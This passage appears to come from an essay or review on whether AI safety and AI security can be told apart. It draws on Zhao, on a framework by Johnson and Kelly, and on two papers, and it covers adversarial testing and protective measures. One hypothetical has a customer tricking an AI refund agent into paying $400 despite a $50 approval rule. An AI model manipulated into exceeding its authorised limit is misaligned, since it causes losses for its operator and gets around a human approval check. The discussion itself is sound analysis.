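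Zhao argues that safety and security can be separated despite their close connection, just as doctors distinguish causes, symptoms and treatments. To study how an attack leads to an accident, engineers need separate words for the two. Zhao cites a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which the safety and security teams build their cases fairly independently and exchange information at agreed points. Some engineers have the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe", which Zhao takes to mean that a security problem can undermine a claim of safety, not that safety and security are the same problem.

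The argument against a sharp line is strongest when someone has to choose protective measures. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a company whose AI agent needs approval for any refund above $50. A customer might trick the agent into paying $400, or the agent might misread $40 as $400. The company loses money either way, and the same few lines of ordinary code can stop both payments. The rule is worded the same for both risks, so whether it is a safety or a security requirement depends on which risk one has in mind. The researchers therefore decided not to use the distinction to choose which requirements to study.

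Separate labels can also produce separate teams that do not talk to each other. *For Policy's Sake* argues for the distinction but acknowledges this risk, and adds that engineers often work on both problems at once. It also warns that regulators may treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter, even when the purpose is to keep people from getting hurt.

The two arguments are compatible because one is about evidence and the other is about protective measures. A developer can report separate figures for how a model performs in ordinary use and under attack without deciding whether the $50 limit belongs to the safety team or the security team.
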